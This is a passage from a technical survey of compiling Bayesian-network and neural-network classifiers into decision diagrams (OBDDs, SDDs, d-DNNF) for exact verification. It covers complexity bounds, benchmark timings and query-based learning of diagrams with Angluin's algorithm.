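$$O\!\left(P\,T + w\,2^{w}\right), \qquad P = \sum_i 2^{p_i},$$

where T is the time for one run of exact inference on the network. P counts the combinations of values within each block, not across blocks. What a block's values imply about the next splitting variable, given the previous one, is the same whatever values the earlier blocks have. The compiler therefore runs inference once for each combination within a block and reuses the result in every subclassifier that reaches it.

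If 24 features form four separate clusters of six, P is 4 × 2⁶ = 256, whereas there are nearly 17 million instances. A chain of hidden variables with two features attached to each is also favourable. Its width is about n/2, so the size bound is of the same order as for naive Bayes, and the number of inference runs grows in proportion to n. A network with no bottleneck has a single block, so the compiler runs inference on every instance.

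The classification threshold t enters only through a₀ and a₁. A verifier who keeps the inference results can therefore recompile the classifier for a different threshold without repeating the inference.

### What takes the time

Shih reports compilation times for networks from the literature, using leaves of each network as features, one root as the class and a threshold of one half. Two of the networks are Win95pts, which diagnoses printer failures, and Andes, which assesses students. The last column gives the compilation time divided by the number of combinations of values in the largest block. Treewidth measures how many variables exact inference has to handle at once, and inference time grows exponentially with treewidth.

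| Network | Treewidth | Class variable | Features | Largest block | Nodes | Seconds | Milliseconds per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| win95pts | 9 | PMem | 16 | 13 | 890 | 5 | 0.6 |
| win95pts | 9 | GRDS | 16 | 15 | 498 | 21 | 0.6 |
| cpcs54 | 14 | x9 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 35 | 17 |
| cpcs54 | 14 | x4 | 13 | 12 | 92 | 69 | 17 |
| Andes | 18 | TK | 24 | 18 | 47 | 11,708 | 45 |
| Andes | 18 | CNBG | 24 | 19 | 2,893 | 24,374 | 46 |
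| Andes | 18 | MDA | 24 | 19 | 5,454 | 26,614 | 51 |
| Andes | 18 | VKE | 24 | 19 | 2,107 | 27,495 | 52 |

The time per combination hardly varies within a network, even though the diagrams differ in size by a factor of more than 100 on Andes. On win95pts the larger diagram took less time than the smaller one. Almost all of the time must therefore go into inference. The size of the largest block determines the amount of inference, which doubles with each feature added to that block.

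The Andes diagram for TK has only 47 nodes but took more than three hours to build. Compilation is still faster than running inference on each of the 2²⁴ instances, which would take nine or ten days at the same inference speed.

Two other networks, tcc4e and emdec6g, were too large for Shih to compile with all their features. A version of tcc4e with 38 features took 91,332 seconds (about 25 hours) to compile and produced a diagram with 22,508 nodes covering about 275 billion instances. For emdec6g, increasing the number of features from 27 to 30 raised the compilation time from 11 to 2,487 seconds. The width grew by only 2, but the largest block grew from 10 features to 21. Adding three more features enlarged that block by 2 and roughly doubled the time.

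It is therefore worth estimating a network's treewidth and block ordering before compiling it, since both estimates take little computation. A large block may shrink if the classifier can do without a few of its features. The diagram's size is harder to predict, although a threshold that puts nearly all instances in one class tends to give a small diagram that compiles quickly.

Compilation times vary between set-ups. Using the same compiler, Stepka and colleagues took about 280 seconds to compile Win95pts, compared with 5 to 21 seconds in Shih's tests. The resulting diagram had 260 nodes. Turning it into clauses added 0.02 seconds, and each query on the clauses took 3.4 seconds on average. They compiled Child, a network of 20 variables, in 4.5 seconds.

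### When features depend directly on each other

The 2019 compiler assumes that the features are leaves, so no feature directly influences another. A tree-augmented naive Bayes classifier violates this assumption. Its class also has an edge to every feature, so there is no bottleneck between the class and the remaining features.

Chubarian and Turán handle this case by extending the running total. If no feature has more than one other feature as a parent, taking logarithms turns the classifier into the test

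$$\sum_{(i,j)} \beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j + \sum_i \alpha_i x_i + \gamma \;\geq\; 0,$$

where the pairs (i, j) are the edges between features. The contribution of a feature now depends on the values of its neighbours. An exact diagram therefore needs nodes that record the running total together with the values of all earlier features that still have a neighbour to come.

A good feature order requires tracking the values of at most 2 log₃ n features at a time. For 81 features, that is 8 values, or 256 combinations for each running total. The number of different totals can still be exponential, so Chubarian and Turán merge similar totals to obtain their polynomial-size approximation. *Approximating bounded tree-width Bayesian network classifiers with OBDD* (2020) extends this result to networks of any fixed treewidth, giving an algorithm that computes an approximate diagram in polynomial time. The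 error can again be measured under the network's own distribution of instances.

### More than two classes

A classifier with several classes picks the most probable class. With three classes, that class may have a probability of only 0.4, so checking whether each class's probability reaches one half would not always identify it.

The lookup by intervals relies on each subclassifier having one cut-off. With three classes and a binary H, the most probable class can change twice as the ratio P(v | H=1)/P(v | H=0) rises, so a subclassifier may have two cut-offs. Another subclassifier then has the same decision function only if both its cut-offs fall in the right intervals, and a search through one sorted list no longer finds it. If H has three values, a single ratio isn't enough to describe v. The compiler therefore required both the class and the splitting variables to be binary.

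The 2026 compiler of Zhang and Darwiche tries to determine the classifier's output before it has set all the features, instead of searching for matching subclassifiers. It starts from a *jointree*, a standard data structure for exact inference that groups the network's variables into overlapping clusters connected in a tree. The variables shared by two neighbouring clusters are called the separator, and fixing their values makes the two sides of the tree independent. A separator can contain several variables with any number of values, so it is less restrictive than a single binary H. The compiler keeps only a part of the jointree that contains the class and all the features, called the *feature tree*, and sets the features in the order it reaches them in this tree.

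For a class i, the compiler collects the instances that do not belong to it. Suppose it has set the features U to u, and a separator S stands between them and the remaining features V. For each rival class j and each value s of the separator, it computes

$$\Delta_s = P(i, \mathbf{u}, s) - P(j, \mathbf{u}, s), \qquad P(i, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) - P(j, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \sum_s \Delta_s\, P(\mathbf{v} \mid s).$$

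If Δ_s is zero or negative for every s, class j is at least as probable as class i whatever values the remaining features take, so the compiler rejects class i without setting them. If Δ_s is positive for every s and every rival class j, class i is the most probable class whatever values those features take. Otherwise, the compiler continues with the next features.

The film classifier shows both outcomes. The compiler has set A, G and F, and N2 is the separator before M. For A = G = F = 1, the differences between class 1 and class 0 are 0.006 for N2 = 0 and 0.064 for N2 = 1. Both are positive, so the answer is 1 and the compiler does not branch on M. For A = G = 1 and F = 0, the differences are −0.027 and 0.004. The signs differ, so the compiler tries both values of M and gets 0 each time. This second case shows that the test can miss cases in which the remaining features make no difference,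 although it never settles an answer wrongly.

The compiled circuit is a d-DNNF because the inputs of each OR gate fix different values for the same features. This makes it fast to count the instances in the target class. For the Andes classifier CNBG, 1,719,892 of the 4,194,304 instances belong to that class.

Even in the worst case, where the compiler never settles an answer early, it does less work than running inference on every instance because it reuses intermediate results from the jointree. For Andes with 22 features, the exponent in the running time averages 27.7, compared with 40 for separate inference runs. For win95pts, it is 17.1 compared with 25.

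Zhang and Darwiche compared the two compilers on 554 problems from the same five networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The 2019 compiler finished 166 and the new one finished 492. For the four Andes classifiers, they compared their results with the published ones from 2019.

| Class variable | Nodes, 2019 | Nodes, 2026 | Seconds, 2026 | Times faster than in 2019 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
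| TK | 47 | 5 | 12 | 980 |
| CNBG | 2,893 | 2,453 | 30 | 810 |
| VKE | 2,107 | 1,725 | 262 | 105 |
| MDA | 5,454 | 2,894 | 1,936 | 14 |

The speed-ups are only approximate, because the older times were measured on a different computer and on versions with 24 features instead of 22. The 554 problems are better evidence, because Zhang and Darwiche ran both programs on them under the same conditions.

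All of these problems have two classes because the older compiler can't handle more. The paper's only multi-class example is a small diagnostic network with three disease types and 18 instances. The network diagnoses type 2 for a patient with high blood pressure, a positive CT scan and a normal heart rate. Changing the blood pressure to normal is enough to change the diagnosis, but getting a diagnosis of type 0 takes at least two changes, such as normal blood pressure and a negative scan. With more than two classes, a verifier who reports a patient's robustness therefore has to say whether any other diagnosis counts as a change or only a particular one.

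The speed of the new compiler on large multi-class networks is still unknown. The number of features also still limits compilation for two-class problems. Tcc4e has 60 leaves that could serve as features and emdec6g has 117, but in the 2026 benchmark the classifiers built from these networks used at most 30 of them.

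## Compiling a neural network neuron by neuron

The compilers for Bayesian networks save work by finding variables that separate one group of features from the rest. For a neural network, a compiler can instead start by compiling each neuron separately, because a step neuron with 0/1 inputs is a small threshold classifier.

Shi and colleagues therefore first compile each neuron into its own decision diagram and connect the diagrams as the neurons are connected, which gives a Boolean circuit for the whole network. Counting the inputs that satisfy this circuit may still be intractable, so they then convert it gate by gate into a single SDD. Layers without weights need no compiling. Max-pooling, for example, outputs the largest of its inputs, so it is an OR gate when the inputs are 0 and 1.

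### One neuron with whole-number weights

The naive Bayes compiler also works on single neurons, but its worst case is of the order of 2^(n/2) nodes, which is 2^128 for a neuron with 256 inputs. If the weights w_i and the threshold T are whole numbers, a diagram with O(nW) nodes is enough, and a compiler can build it in O(nW) time, where

$$W = |T| + \sum_i |w_i|.$$

The algorithm reads the inputs in a fixed order and tracks the remaining sum needed to reach the threshold, starting at T. It subtracts the weight of each input that is 1 and leaves the sum unchanged for each input that is 0. After the last input, the output is 1 if the remaining sum is 0 or less. Partial instances with the same remaining sum at the same depth share a node. The remaining sum is always a whole number and can take at most W + 1 values, so no level has more than W + 1 nodes.

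For the film neuron, which fires when A + G + M + 3F ≥ 4, W is 4 + 6 = 10. Taking the inputs in the order A, G, F, M, the algorithm goes through the following states.

| Next feature | Sum still needed | Needed after a 0 | Needed after a 1 | Function from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 | F AND (A OR G OR M) |
| G | 4 | 4 | 3 | F AND (G OR M) |
| G | 3 | 3 | 2 | F |
| F | 4 | 4 | 1 | F AND M |
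| F | 3 | 3 | 0 | F |
| F | 2 | 2 | −1 | F |
| M | 4, 3 or 2 | the same | one less | always 0 |
| M | 1 | 1 | 0 | M |
| M | 0 or −1 | the same | one less | always 1 |

That makes 12 nodes, since the last level has six different sums. Reducing the diagram merges the two F nodes that compute the same function and removes every test that makes no difference. This leaves the five nodes given earlier for this order.

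The interval-based compiler never builds more nodes than this, because equal sums always fall in the same interval. The whole-number case adds a guarantee that there are few distinct sums.

### How many digits a neuron needs

A trained neuron usually has real-valued weights. To apply the O(nW) bound, a verifier multiplies the weights and the threshold by a constant and drops the digits after the decimal point. For the neuron that fires when 1.15X + 0.95Y − 1.05Z ≥ 0.52, multiplying by 100 loses nothing and gives W = 367. Multiplying by 10 gives 11X + 9Y − 10Z ≥ 5, which has W = 35 and happens to be the same Boolean function. Truncating without multiplying gives X − Z ≥ 0, a different function that ignores Y and outputs 1 when all three inputs are off.

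Each extra digit of precision makes W about ten times larger, so the running time is polynomial in the magnitude of the weights but exponential in their number of digits.

Shi and colleagues tested how many digits of precision a useful classifier needs. They trained a single neuron to tell handwritten zeros from ones in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, using ten random seeds. Average test accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The number of nodes grew exponentially with the digits of precision, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory. Repeating the experiment on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits gave a similar pattern.

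The bound helps explain the memory problem. If one digit means whole numbers up to 9, the weights of 256 inputs add up to at most 2,304, so nW is at most about 590,000, ignoring the threshold. With five digits, it is at most about 6.6 billion.

These accuracies measure how often the rounded neuron matches the correct labels, not how often it matches the original neuron. The two neurons could be equally accurate on test images and still disagree on a large share of the 2^256 possible images. A proof from the diagram holds only for the rounded neuron, so anyone relying on the proof would need to use that neuron. In this experiment, doing so would lower accuracy only slightly.

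### Joining the neurons into one SDD

Connecting tractable diagrams does not guarantee a tractable circuit. Suppose one hidden neuron computes A OR G, another computes G OR M, and the output neuron fires when both are on. The network then computes G OR (A AND M), which is 1 on 5/8 of instances. Each hidden neuron is on for 3/4 of instances, but multiplying these fractions gives the wrong answer, 9/16, because both neurons take G as an input.

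The second stage removes such overlaps. The program creates a one-variable SDD for every input of the network, then visits the gates from the bottom up, so that each gate's inputs already have SDDs when the program reaches it. At each gate, it joins these SDDs with AND or OR, or negates one. In the example, joining the SDDs of the two hidden neurons gives an SDD for G OR (A AND M), on which counting is correct.

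A single join of SDDs of sizes s and t takes O(st) time if the program accepts a result that could still be compressed, because it combines each part of one with each part of the other at most once. However, the result can itself have a size on the order of s × t, and the next join starts from there. For ten SDDs of size 20, the size bound grows from 20 to 400, then to 8,000, and finally to about 10^13. Real SDDs often stay far below this bound, but no method can always avoid large ones unless P = NP, because a network can represent any CNF formula and a polynomial limit on the whole sequence of joins would make satisfiability solvable in polynomial time.

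Shi and colleagues measured SDD sizes for a small convolutional network, which applies the same neuron, called a filter, to one patch of the image after another. A 3 by 3 pixel filter moves across the 16 by 16 image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 by 7 grid of outputs. A 2 by 2 filter then reduces this grid to 3 by 3, and the output neuron takes those nine values as input. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so the group could use the exact neuron compiler without rounding any weights.

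| Task | Test accuracy | SDD nodes | SDD size (edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

The two networks for telling 1 from 2 have the same layout and differ only in the random seed used for training, yet one network's SDD has six times as many nodes as the other's. The layout alone therefore doesn't determine the size of the SDD.

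The network's limited connectivity probably makes it easier to compile. The patches of the 2 by 2 filter don't overlap, so each neuron in the second layer depends on a 5 by 5 square of pixels that shares only its edges with the neighbouring squares. The last three rows and columns of the image also don't affect the output, which leaves at most 169 of the 256 pixels. A network in which every neuron depends on every pixel is much harder to compile.

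### Encoding a binarised neuron

Each neuron inside a block of a binarised network tests whether at least k of n conditions hold. Zhang and colleagues used this in 2021 to build BDD4BNN, a compiler that produces OBDDs. *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes BDD4BNN's successor, BNNQuanalyst, which can use many processor cores at once.

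The compiler first calculates k from the neuron's parameters. A neuron adds up its n inputs of ±1 with their weights, adds a bias b, subtracts μ, divides by σ, multiplies by α and adds γ. It outputs +1 if the result is at least 0. For a positive α, this is the same as requiring at least

$$k = \left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n + \mu - b - \frac{\gamma\sigma}{\alpha}\right) \right\rceil$$

conditions to hold, where an input with weight +1 must be on and an input with weight −1 must be off. For the three-input neuron used earlier to explain the SAT encoding, the formula again gives k = 2. If α is negative, the compiler reverses all the conditions and adjusts the threshold.

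A diagram for "at least k of n" only has to track how many conditions have held and how many have failed. After k successes the answer is 1, and after n − k + 1 failures it is 0. The nodes therefore form a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns, in which a success leads one row down and a failure one column to the right. For "at least 2 of A, G and M" the grid has 2 × 2 = 4 nodes. For a neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50, it has 50 × 51 = 2,550.

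This is O((n − k)k) nodes. The general algorithm for integer weights gives O(n²) nodes in this case, since W is on the order of n.

The compiler fills the grid from the end, so both children of a new node already exist and each node takes constant time to build. In the 2023 study, an older method based on dynamic programming took 1,123 seconds on a constraint that allows 200 of 784 pixels to change, while the grid method took 0.06 seconds.

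The input region has the same form. An image lies within r flips of a given image if the two agree on at least n − r of their n pixels. For 784 pixels and four flips, the grid has 780 × 5 = 3,900 nodes and represents 15.7 billion images. The compiler can also handle regions in which chosen pixels may take any values and the rest stay fixed.

### Composing the blocks

To encode a whole block, the compiler adds a variable for each neuron's output and requires it to be 1 exactly when the neuron's condition holds. It then joins these requirements with AND to get one diagram that relates the block's inputs to its outputs.

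The order of the joins affects compilation time. The compiler splits the neurons into two halves, builds a diagram for each half in the same way, and then joins the two. This takes as many joins as adding the neurons one by one, but the intermediate diagrams are smaller. On a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, splitting cut the time for a region of four flips from 6,319 to 1,599 seconds.

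The compiler then joins the diagrams of successive blocks and removes the variables between them. The combined diagram contains an input-output pair if some setting of the removed variables is consistent with both. The final block selects a class if it beats every other class, and each of these comparisons is one "at least k" constraint. The compiler builds a separate diagram for each class, so finding how often a tree is classified as a car requires only the car diagram.

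The compiler encodes each block after the first only for the patterns that the previous block can produce from the chosen region. This avoids most of the work of encoding the block for every possible input. For example, only 5,051 images are within two pixel flips of a given 100-pixel image, so a first layer of 100 neurons can produce at most 5,051 of its 2^100 output patterns from that region.

For example, consider the small network with hidden neurons A OR G and G OR M. If the region consists of the instance A = G = M = 1 and every instance one flip away, both hidden neurons are always on. Only one of the four hidden patterns remains, and the network outputs 1 for it, so the network is robust on this region.

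Propagating the region forward helps greatly when the region is small. On two networks with 100 inputs, the 2023 compiler took about two seconds or less for regions of two flips. Without propagation, every run exceeded eight hours or 256 GB of memory, even with 39 parallel workers. When the region is the whole input space, the benefit depends on the layers. Propagation still helps with a network with 16 inputs and a first layer of 25 neurons, because at most 2^16 of the layer's 2^25 patterns can occur. On two other small networks, nearly all patterns could occur, so the extra work only slowed the compiler down.

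### Small regions and whole input spaces

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into ten classes, shrinking the images for networks with fewer than 784 inputs. The table gives the average time to compile the region around an image, using 39 workers and ten images per network. The averages exclude runs that exceeded the limits of eight hours and 256 GB. Brackets show how many runs finished if fewer than ten did.

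| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | 2 flips | 3 flips | 4 flips | 5 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 1.1 s | 1.7 s | 5.6 s | 50 s |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 2.8 s | 5.9 s | 45 s | 1,086 s (8) |
| 784 | 100 | 85.1% | 70 s | 102 s | 1,962 s (9) | 5,702 s (2) |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 36 s | 45 s | 38 s | 272 s |

The network in the last row has 200 hidden neurons, twice as many as the one above it, but was much easier to compile for the five-flip region, which contains about 2.5 trillion images. The group suspects that the number of neurons per layer matters most. Another reason may be that this network's output seldom changes within a few flips. If the output never changes in a region, its diagram is the same as the region's diagram. For such regions of four flips, the group counted 3,901 nodes, made up of the grid's 3,900 nodes and one endpoint.

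A verifier can enlarge a region without starting again. To go from four flips to five, the compiler encodes only the images exactly five flips away and joins the result to the existing diagrams with OR. On the one network compiled with both methods, the direct encoding was far faster than learning the diagram from queries.

Compiling a network for all inputs is much harder.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Test accuracy | Nodes in all ten diagrams | Time with 39 workers |
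|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25, 20 | 14.9% | 16,834 | 0.3 s |
| 16 | 64, 32, 20 | 25.1% | 19,535 | 1 s |
| 25 | 25, 25, 20 | 33.7% | 5,071,376 | 13 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.1% | 153,448,311 | 111 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | none | over 8 hours |

The network with 64 inputs has only ten hidden neurons, the fewest in the table, so the number of inputs must be the main obstacle. A diagram for one neuron tracks a single running count, which has at most 33 possible values after 32 of the 64 pixels. A diagram for a block has to track the counts of all its neurons together. Ten neurons can have so many combinations of counts that the only useful limit is the number of ways to set the first 32 pixels, about 4.3 billion.

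The networks that did compile are also poor classifiers. The one with 36 inputs classifies only 27% of test digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing. The group included these networks to study the encoding, not for practical use.

These results only appear to conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who compiled networks with 256 inputs for all images into SDDs of at most 5,900 nodes. Each neuron in those networks read at most nine values, and the networks chose between two classes. In the binarised networks, every neuron reads the whole previous layer, and there are ten classes. The target forms differ too, so the two sets of results don't show whether SDDs or OBDDs are better for neural networks. They suggest that a verifier who can choose the architecture should prefer small filters with little overlap if the proof has to cover every input.

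### Exact counts against approximate ones

The 2023 study also compares exact counting with NPAQ, the approximate counter of Baluta and colleagues. The comparison has 360 tasks, covering four networks, 30 images and regions of two, three and four flips. Each task is to count the images in a region that the network classifies differently from the original image. BNNQuanalyst solved all 360, while NPAQ solved 294 and exceeded eight hours on the other 66.

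NPAQ guarantees that its estimate will be within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count in at least 80% of runs. All 294 estimates were within 20% of the exact count. This is reassuring for users of approximate counters on larger networks, where no exact count is available for comparison, but the test covers only regions small enough for both tools.

With a single worker, BNNQuanalyst was on average between 6 and 2,389 times faster than NPAQ, depending on the network and the distance. The times for the network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons show that the speedup shrinks as the region grows.

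| Flips | NPAQ | BNNQuanalyst, one worker | BNNQuanalyst, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 478 s | 1.6 s | 1.9 s |
| 3 | 2,762 s | 35 s | 4.0 s |
| 4 | 5,197 s | 672 s | 44 s |

NPAQ's time grew about elevenfold from two flips to four, while BNNQuanalyst's time with one worker grew about four hundredfold. In the separate ten-image test at five flips, BNNQuanalyst with one worker failed on three images and took 17,256 seconds on average for the other seven. An approximate count may well be faster at five or more flips.

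Nearly all of BNNQuanalyst's time goes into building the diagrams. Counting on a finished diagram took less than five seconds on average, even with about 870,000 nodes. The tool's speed depends partly on building the diagram block by block. When the group tried to build diagrams from the clauses that NPAQ generates, all twelve runs timed out. The smallest of those formulas had 337,646 variables, for a network with only 100 inputs, and a program given only the clauses can't easily propagate the region from one block to the next.

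### Developments since 2023

No newer compiler that turns BNNs directly into decision diagrams seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but approximate counters have improved. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang et al., 2025) presents one that handles each neuron as a unit. The paper's tests include PBCount, an exact counter for weighted inequalities, which solved none of the problems. They do not include BNNQuanalyst, so it is unclear at what region size the best approximate counter now outperforms the best exact method.

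Other target forms might allow larger networks. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes d4, a compiler that produces d-DNNF circuits and can handle formulas that no SDD compiler can. One example is a 6 by 6 Sudoku, though a 9 by 9 one is still too large. Unlike SDDs, these circuits are not easy to combine, so a verifier could not use them to build up a network neuron by neuron. It would have to give the compiler the clauses for the whole network at once.

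In *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (2025), Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues study tensor trains, which represent a function as a product of matrices, one for each feature. They prove that tensor trains are more compact than OBDDs and support the same operations in polynomial time. It is not yet known whether trained networks have small tensor trains.

Many practical networks store their weights and activations in several bits, such as four or eight. *QVIP* (2022), which verifies such networks by integer programming, states that decision diagrams can hardly be extended to them because the space of possible values is too large. A four-bit activation takes four binary variables in a diagram, compared with one for a binarised neuron, and the number of variables in binarised networks is already a problem for the compilers.

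## Learning the diagram of a binarised network by asking questions

The compilers described so far read a classifier's probabilities or weights. The 2019 method of Shih, Darwiche and Choi instead learns the diagram of a binarised network from answers to queries about the network, by adapting an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

### Angluin's algorithm

A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a word one symbol at a time, moving between a finite number of states, and accepts the word if it finishes in an accepting state. Angluin's algorithm, L*, finds the smallest automaton for an unknown set of words by asking two kinds of question. A *membership query* asks whether one word belongs to the set. An *equivalence query* asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the words in the set. If it doesn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a word that the automaton wrongly accepts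 or rejects. The *teacher* is whatever answers the queries.

If adding the same suffix to two prefixes gives one word in the set and one outside it, the prefixes must lead to different states, because from a shared state the automaton would accept both words or reject both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton has exactly one state for each group of prefixes that no suffix separates in this way.

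For example, let the unknown set contain the words of 0s and 1s in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three, including zero. L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix, and fills it in with membership queries. At first the only suffix is the empty one. The empty word is in the set and the word 1 is not, so the automaton needs at least two states. The prefixes 0, 10 and 11 each have the same row as one of these two words, so the learner proposes a two-state automaton that accepts only words without 1s. The teacher returns the counterexample 111.

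The proposed automaton treats the prefixes 11 and 1 in the same way. However, appending the suffix 1 to them gives 111, which is in the set, and 11, which is not. The learner adds this suffix as a column, and the row for 11 now differs from the other two.

| Prefix | Followed by nothing | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | 0 |
| 1 | no | no | 1 |
| 11 | no | yes | 2 |
| 0 | yes | no | 0 |
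| 10 | no | no | 1 |
| 110 | no | yes | 2 |
| 111 | yes | no | 0 |

The last four rows give the transitions, and the resulting three-state automaton is correct. *Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) describes this way of analysing a counterexample, which Rivest and Schapire devised. The method finds the new suffix by binary search, so the number of membership queries grows only logarithmically with the counterexample's length.

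For any two states in the learner's automaton, the table contains a suffix that proves they are different. The automaton therefore never has more states than the smallest correct one. Each counterexample adds at least one state, so if the smallest correct automaton has n states, the learner reaches it after at most n equivalence queries.

### From automata to ordered diagrams

An OBDD over m variables is much like an automaton that reads words of m bits. In the film classifier with variable order A, G, F, M, the suffix 10 distinguishes the prefixes 11 and 00, because 1110 is positive and 0010 is negative. No suffix distinguishes 11 from 01, so both lead to the same node.

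The main difference is that an automaton has to read every symbol, whereas a diagram can skip features that don't matter. The smallest automaton for the film classifier has nine states, while the diagram has seven nodes, counting the endpoints. The automaton needs one extra state to read G after A = 1, and another to read M when the answer is already certain to be 1.

Gavaldà and Guijarro adapted Angluin's method to diagrams in *Learning ordered binary decision diagrams*. Their algorithm uses membership and equivalence queries to find the smallest diagram for a given variable order in polynomial time. They also prove that, unless P = NP, a polynomial-time learner needs both kinds of query and a fixed order to guarantee the smallest diagram. A verifier therefore has to choose the variable order before learning starts. Membership queries alone are not enough because a learner that has received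 only negative answers would have to try every remaining instance to rule out a single positive one.

*An Efficient Exact Learning Algorithm for Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 1997) reduced the number of membership queries by a factor of m. Its algorithm replaces the table with a small tree of tests for each level of the diagram. The tree determines which known node, if any, a given prefix leads to. Shih, Darwiche and Choi cite the 2005 journal version.

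The tests work because a reduced diagram checks a feature only where it affects the answer. For each node, the learner stores one setting of the later features for which flipping the node's own feature changes the answer. To check whether another prefix leads to the same node, it adds this setting to the prefix and makes two queries, one with the node's feature off and one with it on. If the answers differ from those stored for the node, the prefix does not lead there. When two nodes on a level give the same answers to this pair of queries, the learner makes one more query, with a suffix that distinguishes them, to find which one the prefix reaches.

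A counterexample can reveal a missing node in two ways. It may show that an edge skips a feature that matters, so the learner inserts a node on that edge. Or it may show that two prefixes sharing a node need different nodes, so the learner splits the shared one. *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams* (Nakamura, 2024) gives pseudocode for both cases and extends the algorithm to functions with more than two output values, such as multi-class classifiers.

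### Learning the film classifier

The table shows a complete run of this algorithm on F AND (A OR G OR M), again with the order A, G, F, M. The learner starts by guessing that the answer is always 0. It never asks for the correct answer to a counterexample, because that must be the opposite of its guess, and it reuses all earlier answers.

| Round | Guess | Counterexample | New membership queries | Added to the diagram |
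|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always 0 | 1111 is positive | none | endpoint 1 |
| 2 | always 1 | 0000 is negative | 1100 is negative, 1110 is positive | a node for F, endpoint 0 |
| 3 | F | 0010 is negative | 1010 is positive | the root, which tests A |
| 4 | A AND F | 0110 is positive | 0100 is negative | a node for G |
| 5 | F AND (A OR G) | 0011 is positive | 1101 is negative | a node for M |
| 6 | F if A or G is on, otherwise M | 0001 is negative | none | a second node for F |
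| 7 | F AND (A OR G OR M) | none | none | nothing |

In round 2, the learner compares the counterexample 0000 with 1111, a known positive input. It tries mixtures of the two and finds that 1110 is positive and 1100 is negative. These differ only in F, so F matters when A and G are on. The learner therefore inserts a node for F and gives its two values separate endpoints.

The guess in round 3 is wrong on only one instance, 0010. Turning A on gives 1010, which is positive, so the root must test A. The learner now has to find where the edge for A = 0 leads. With M off, turning F on changes the answer after the prefix 11 but not after 00, since 0000 and 0010 are both negative. The prefix 00 therefore does not lead to the existing F node, and the learner connects the edge to endpoint 0. The edge skips three features, and the learner records their values, 010, from the instance that led it to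 this endpoint, 0010.

In round 4, 0110 is positive and 0010 is negative, so the output depends on G when A = 0. When G = 1, 0100 and 0110 get the same answers as 1100 and 1110, so the edge for G = 1 leads to the existing F node.

In round 5, 0011 differs from 0010 only in M. The learner inserts a node for M on the edge for A = G = 0, but the edge still skips F, for which it has recorded a 1. The next guess therefore does not test F on these films and is wrong on 0001, which has marketing but no famous cast. Comparing 0001 with 0011 shows that an F node is missing. Also in round 5, the learner asks about 1101 to check whether the edge from the first F node to endpoint 0 should pass through the M node too. It should not, because 1100 and 1101 are both negative.

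The result is the same five-node diagram as before, plus two endpoints. The learner made seven equivalence queries and saw the answers for 11 of the 16 instances, six of them as counterexamples. Rounds 1, 2 and 4 had other possible counterexamples, which would have led to the same final diagram by a different route.

On so small a function, learning saves little over trying every instance. For a diagram with n nodes over m variables, Zhang and colleagues give the cost as

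$$n \text{ equivalence queries} \quad\text{and}\quad 6n^2 + n \log m \text{ membership queries.}$$

The logarithmic term is twice as large in Nakamura's own 1997 bound, but this hardly matters because the quadratic term dominates. The quadratic term arises because the learner may have to compare the prefix of each edge with many nodes on the same level. Nakamura's 2024 analysis lowers the coefficient of n² from 6 to 4. The number of instances does not appear in the 1997 bound. For a diagram of 1,000 nodes over 64 pixels, that bound is about 6 million membership queries, whereas there are about 1.8 × 10^19 possible images.

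### A SAT solver as the teacher

A program can answer membership queries about a neural network by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder, because the program has to compare the network with the diagram on every instance in the input region. Shih, Darwiche and Choi start with an encoding of the network and region like the one described earlier. They then add clauses for the current diagram and require the network and the diagram to disagree.

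A standard way to translate a diagram is to give each node a variable v for the answer from that node on. If the node tests X, and h and l are the variables of the nodes it leads to for X = 1 and X = 0, four clauses are enough:

$$(\neg v \lor \neg X \lor h),\quad (v \lor \neg X \lor \neg h),\quad (\neg v \lor X \lor l),\quad (v \lor X \lor \neg l).$$

If the SAT solver finds a solution, its input values are a counterexample for the learner. If it proves that no solution exists, the diagram is correct on the whole region. In round 5 of the film example, the only input values that satisfy all the clauses are 0011.

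Restricting verification to a small region can make the diagram much simpler. Suppose the region contains only 1111 and the four instances one flip away. Of these five, the film classifier outputs 0 only on 1101. The learner first guesses "always 0" and receives the counterexample 1111, then guesses "always 1" and receives 1101. Its third guess, F, is correct on all five instances, so learning ends after three equivalence queries.

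This diagram can be wrong outside the region, as it is on 0010. To count instances in the region, a verifier must therefore first combine the learned diagram with the region's diagram using AND. The diagrams that Zhang and colleagues build directly already include the region, so they give 0 for every instance outside it.

### Learning compared with direct encoding

Shih, Darwiche and Choi tested their method on a network that tells the digits 0 and 8 apart in images of 8 by 8 pixels with 94% accuracy. The network has 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues reran the learner on the same network and compared it with their direct encoding. They reported that the learner took 403 seconds to learn a diagram for the images within six flips.

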